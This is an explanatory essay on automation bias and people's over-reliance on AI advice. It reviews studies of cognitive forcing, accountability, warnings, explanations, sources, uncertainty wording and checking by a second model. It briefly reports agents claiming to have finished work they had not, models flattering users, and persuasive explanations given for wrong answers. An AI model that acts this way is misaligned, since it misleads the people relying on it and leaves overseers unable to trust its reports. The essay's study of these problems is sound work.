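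Buçinca and colleagues found no difference in how well the three designs worked, so their results don't show that deciding first is better than waiting. People found the forcing designs more complex. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its suggestion was wrong. A company that chose its interface by user ratings might well pick one that lets more errors through.

A milder approach is to give people part of the explanation and leave them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that this reduced over-reliance among 264 people looking for the shortest route through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. But *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and notes that doctors can develop alert fatigue.

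The transport officer can't write every report herself before reading the software's version, because that would use up all the time it saves her. But she could take ten seconds to write down roughly how much she expects passenger numbers to have changed. If she writes 3%, the software's 12% will stand out.

### Accountability, training and warnings

People may also check more carefully if they know they will have to justify their decisions. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held students using a simulated flight display accountable for different things. Those accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors.

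What people are held accountable for probably affects how they check. If the officer's manager asks only why a report was late, she has a reason to check less. If he asks about errors she accepted but never about correct figures she rejected, she has a reason to reject too much.

In the same researchers' study of professional pilots, however, telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with, so an employer might not be able to create that feeling. Shaw and Nave's bonuses and feedback had a clearer effect, leading people to reject more of the chatbot's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones.

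Training has also had mixed results. In another flight-display experiment from 2000, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Adding a second crew member reduced neither. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some of their 24 volunteers experience an aid's failures during training. Those volunteers later checked its advice more thoroughly, but this did not stop them from following wrong advice. General AI training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan either.

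Training is more promising when it covers where a particular tool fails. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which people who received descriptions of an AI system's typical failures caught more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. For the officer, a note that the software often confuses calendar years with financial years would be more useful than another reminder to be careful.

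Blanchard and colleagues found the weakest and most mixed evidence for general warnings, which are the easiest measure for an organisation to adopt. In one study they cite, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

In the most useful direct comparison, *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. About half of the advice on the logic questions was right.

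A quarter of the participants saw plain advice. Others saw the same advice with either a sentence reminding them to check it or highlights on the words where the model had been uncertain. The rest saw reasoning that implied an answer without stating it. The table covers the logic questions where a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Advice | Followed wrong advice | Followed right advice | Time spent on advice |
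|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 66% | Baseline |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 71% | Similar |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% | Longer |
| With answer only implied | 37% | 58% | Longest |

All three measures reduced over-reliance in this study, but highlighting and implied answers also seem to have made people reject more correct advice. This could be chance, but if the effect is real, both measures would do harm with a more accurate tool. With half of the advice correct, people correctly decided whether to follow it 55% of the time for plain advice and 57% with highlighting. If 90% of the advice had been correct, and people had followed correct and incorrect advice as often as they did in the study, those figures would have been 64% and 53%.

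The disclaimer did well on all three counts, but only on the logic questions. None of the measures improved appropriate reliance when people estimated the contents of the jars. Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons of how selectively people relied on the advice, and the disclaimer's result on the logic questions was the only significant improvement. Chance alone would produce a result that strong about once in 25 comparisons, so with twelve comparisons it may well be a fluke. Bo and colleagues suspect that a fixed disclaimer would lose its effect as people got used to it.

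Highlighting may have failed because it marks words that were hard for the model to predict, even when the facts aren't in doubt. A model can give "fell" and "dropped" similar probabilities, yet give a high probability to an incorrect figure of 12%. Implied answers took more effort to use, and some people in the jar task seem to have ignored the advice instead, as the cost-benefit account of checking would predict.

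### Why an explanation can persuade without helping

In 2021 Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people combine their own judgement with an AI's. Participants judged the tone of product reviews and answered LSAT questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

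An explanation helps someone check an answer only if it would look different when the answer is wrong, as the highlighted paths did in the maze experiments. Suppose the officer thinks there is an 80% chance that a figure is right, or odds of 4 to 1. The software can give a convincing explanation for 95% of its right figures and 85% of its wrong ones. Reading a convincing explanation should therefore multiply her odds by 95/85, which raises the probability to only about 82%. If she feels much surer than that, the explanation has raised her confidence more than the evidence justifies.

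Language models can often produce good explanations for wrong answers. *Who Does What?* found in experiments that models supporting decisions gave explanations of similar quality for opposite decisions, often in the same or similar words. If the officer asks why bus use fell by 12%, the model might mention higher fares, home working and a cold winter, which would explain a 2% fall just as well.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations and sources separately. The researchers gave 308 people eight factual questions that most people can't answer, along with answers from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. When a correct answer had no sources, adding an explanation raised the share of people who agreed with it from 67.2% to 78.2%. According to Blanchard and colleagues, explanations also increased reliance on wrong answers.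 People didn't spend significantly longer on answers with explanations, which suggests that many took the explanation as reassurance and did little extra checking.

Some explanations exposed an error by contradicting the answer. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this, and none of the explanations for right answers did. A contradiction was therefore a very good sign of an error, but readers could not use it to catch the other nine wrong answers.

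*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) seems to show more benefit from explanations. In this experiment, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked without AI. GPT-4 gave the others either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

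Spitzer and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time when they saw the plain version. They did worse with the list of five. When its first diagnosis was wrong, they gave that diagnosis at least 63% of the time, possibly because a list discourages people from thinking of anything else.

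GPT-4 was also right more often when the researchers asked it to reason step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75% for a plain diagnosis. When they looked only at cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage, so some of its benefit probably came from more accurate diagnoses rather than better checking. The experiment also provides little evidence about how people handle errors in reasoning, because only four cases had a wrong diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning was about three times as long as the plain output, which gives busy doctors more to read.

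### Evidence the checker can open

A source can show that an answer is wrong even when the explanation sounds convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* also reports a smaller study in which people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. On 11 occasions ChatGPT was wrong but the participant answered correctly, and on seven of those the participant had checked sources. One person accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about the board game Go until a source showed that ChatGPT had the board size wrong.

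Sources don't always help. In four of the 30 cases where people checked them, they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer. Just seeing a list of sources also made people more confident, unless the links were broken or irrelevant. Sources help only if people can open them, and most answers in the large collections of real chats contained no web address.

Even with a working link, someone has to find the right passage. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to help people find it. They asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the claimed fact, chosen by a search method that counts matching words. The third saw a language model's explanation.

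The study reports each group's accuracy and how often it accepted the facts. We can use these to estimate how many wrong and right facts people accepted.

| Support | Wrong facts accepted | Right facts accepted | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 26% | 91% | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 19% | 84% | 33.0 |
| Model's explanation | 60% | 98% | 25.4 |

People checked facts fastest with the model's explanation, but they accepted more than twice as many wrong facts as those with the full article. They were as confident as the other groups and had more trust in the AI that had extracted the facts. The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because people with the explanation also accepted nearly all the right facts. A company that measured only speed, confidence and overall accuracy would probably choose the explanation.

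The explanation might have worked better if the model had looked for errors. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each fact, but they had instructed the model to justify the fact. The model sometimes pointed out an error anyway. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when people mistake a one-sided justification for a check, but it didn't test how they would respond to an honest check.

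With the paragraphs, people also wrongly rejected more correct statements. Checking forty statements this way would take the officer about 22 minutes, compared with 31 with the full document. But if she behaved like the participants, she would wrongly reject about six of the 39 correct statements, rather than three or four. If she then spent five minutes on each of those rejections, the full document would be faster overall. The paragraphs worked best for simple facts such as a place name. For lists and summaries, people with the full article seemed to be more accurate, probably because three paragraphs can leave out something important.

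A tool could combine retrieved evidence with cognitive forcing by showing the evidence before the answer. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built such a system for food scientists and watched six people use it. Some traced suspicious answers back to gaps in the database. But users had no way to notice when the evidence left out something they didn't already know. The study is too small to show whether the design helps people catch more errors, but the same limit applies to any tool that chooses the evidence for its user. If the officer's software retrieves only an old press release, she can notice the gap only if she already knows that the bus company's return exists.

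### How sure does the answer sound?

Expressions of uncertainty in a model's output can also help. In an experiment with 404 people, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But…*) found that participants answering medical questions relied less on wrong answers and were more accurate when the system expressed uncertainty, particularly in the first person. This worked better than most warnings do, perhaps because the doubt concerns a particular answer.

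Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers beginning with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". If a model expresses uncertainty this way about answers that have a 70% chance of being right, people will therefore reject many correct answers.

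Confident wording helps only if it matches accuracy. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. But the model also has to give lower confidence to the statements that are more likely to be wrong. If 39 out of 40 statements are right and the model gives 97.5% confidence for every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but the officer can't tell which statement to check.

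This would matter a lot to someone with little time. The officer can check two statements in the ten minutes the council gives her. If she picks them at random, she has a 5% chance of finding the one error. If the software flags the two most doubtful statements and the error is among them 70% of the time, her chance rises to 70%. In Ahuja's study, stated confidence did reduce the need for checking, but it was almost useless for summaries, which are closer to her reports.

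Even sensible wording can have unintended effects. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* warns designers that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and advises testing them with the system's intended users.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says Claude should admit what it doesn't know, express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and be honest about what it did and didn't do, including any mistakes. The constitution allows reliance that people would endorse if they thought about it. For instance, someone who wants a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it.

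OpenAI's Model Spec (2025 editions) says models should express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does. It ranks responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Both documents also tell models not to flatter users.

The ranking accounts for the downside of hedging, but it doesn't settle when a model should hedge, which depends on how bad each outcome is. Suppose a confident answer scores 2 if right and −2 if wrong, a hedged answer scores 1 or −1, and no answer scores 0. The model should then answer confidently whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and never needs to hedge. If a confident wrong answer scores −6 instead, the model should answer confidently only when it is at least 83% likely to be right, and hedge between 50% and 83%. A wrong bus figure may warrant −6, but a wrong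 film suggestion probably doesn't.

Rules like these describe how developers want models to behave, but models don't always follow them. In 2025 OpenAI published results for two of its smaller models on a set of hard factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A ranking by correct answers would put the older model first, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

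The newer model followed the rule on uncertainty much better, but more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong. The results show that developers can greatly reduce confident errors without making a model more knowledgeable, and that a common way of scoring models discourages developers from doing so. They don't show how often current models are wrong, because the questions were unusually difficult and both models are now old.

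Evidence on the other rules is also mixed. An agent can show the developer where to look with one sentence, such as "I didn't test return tickets." But many developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said that agents often claimed to have finished when they hadn't.

Encouraging models to correct users may be even harder, because people like agreement. In 2025 Cheng and colleagues reported that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, and that users rated flattering answers more highly. They studied personal conduct, not factual errors, but the incentive is similar. If the officer asks the software why bus use fell by 12%, she may be happier to get three plausible reasons than to learn that it fell by 2%, though the correction would help her much more.

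### Can a second model do the checking?

Developers could take back some of the checking from users by having a second model check each answer before the user sees it, though they would pay for the extra computing time. This helps most when the second model can do something that people do badly, such as the tiring work of comparing every figure in a long report with its source. In Anthropic's experiment, software also stopped many more dangerous commands than people did.

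In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. It found more bugs than human reviewers hired for the work, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Their work had changed from finding bugs to deciding which of the reported bugs were real.

Suppose the officer's software writes 100 reports, and 20 of them are wrong. A second model flags 90% of the wrong reports and 10% of the right ones. The officer reads the 26 flagged reports instead of all 100, and only two wrong ones go unflagged.

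The result is much worse if the models share errors. If both rely on the same old press release for ten of the wrong reports, the second model may miss all ten. It flags nine of the other ten. The officer now reads 17 flagged reports, and 11 wrong ones get through. Asking the second model to check again won't help, because it has no new evidence.

Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models, found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose wrong answers at random, they would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when different companies had made them. Using another company's model to check the output is therefore only a partial solution.

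A second model can also make the officer less careful. If she checks only the reports it flags, every error it misses becomes an omission error of hers. Being told that another AI had checked an answer may also have reassured people in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, who didn't test that effect separately.

Giving the checker different evidence probably helps more than giving the same evidence to a different model. A simple program that compared each report with the bus company's return would catch the 12%, even if every language model had learned the wrong figure. The officer should also check a few reports that nothing flagged. If ten of those 83 reports contained one or two errors, she would know the second model was missing far more than she had assumed.
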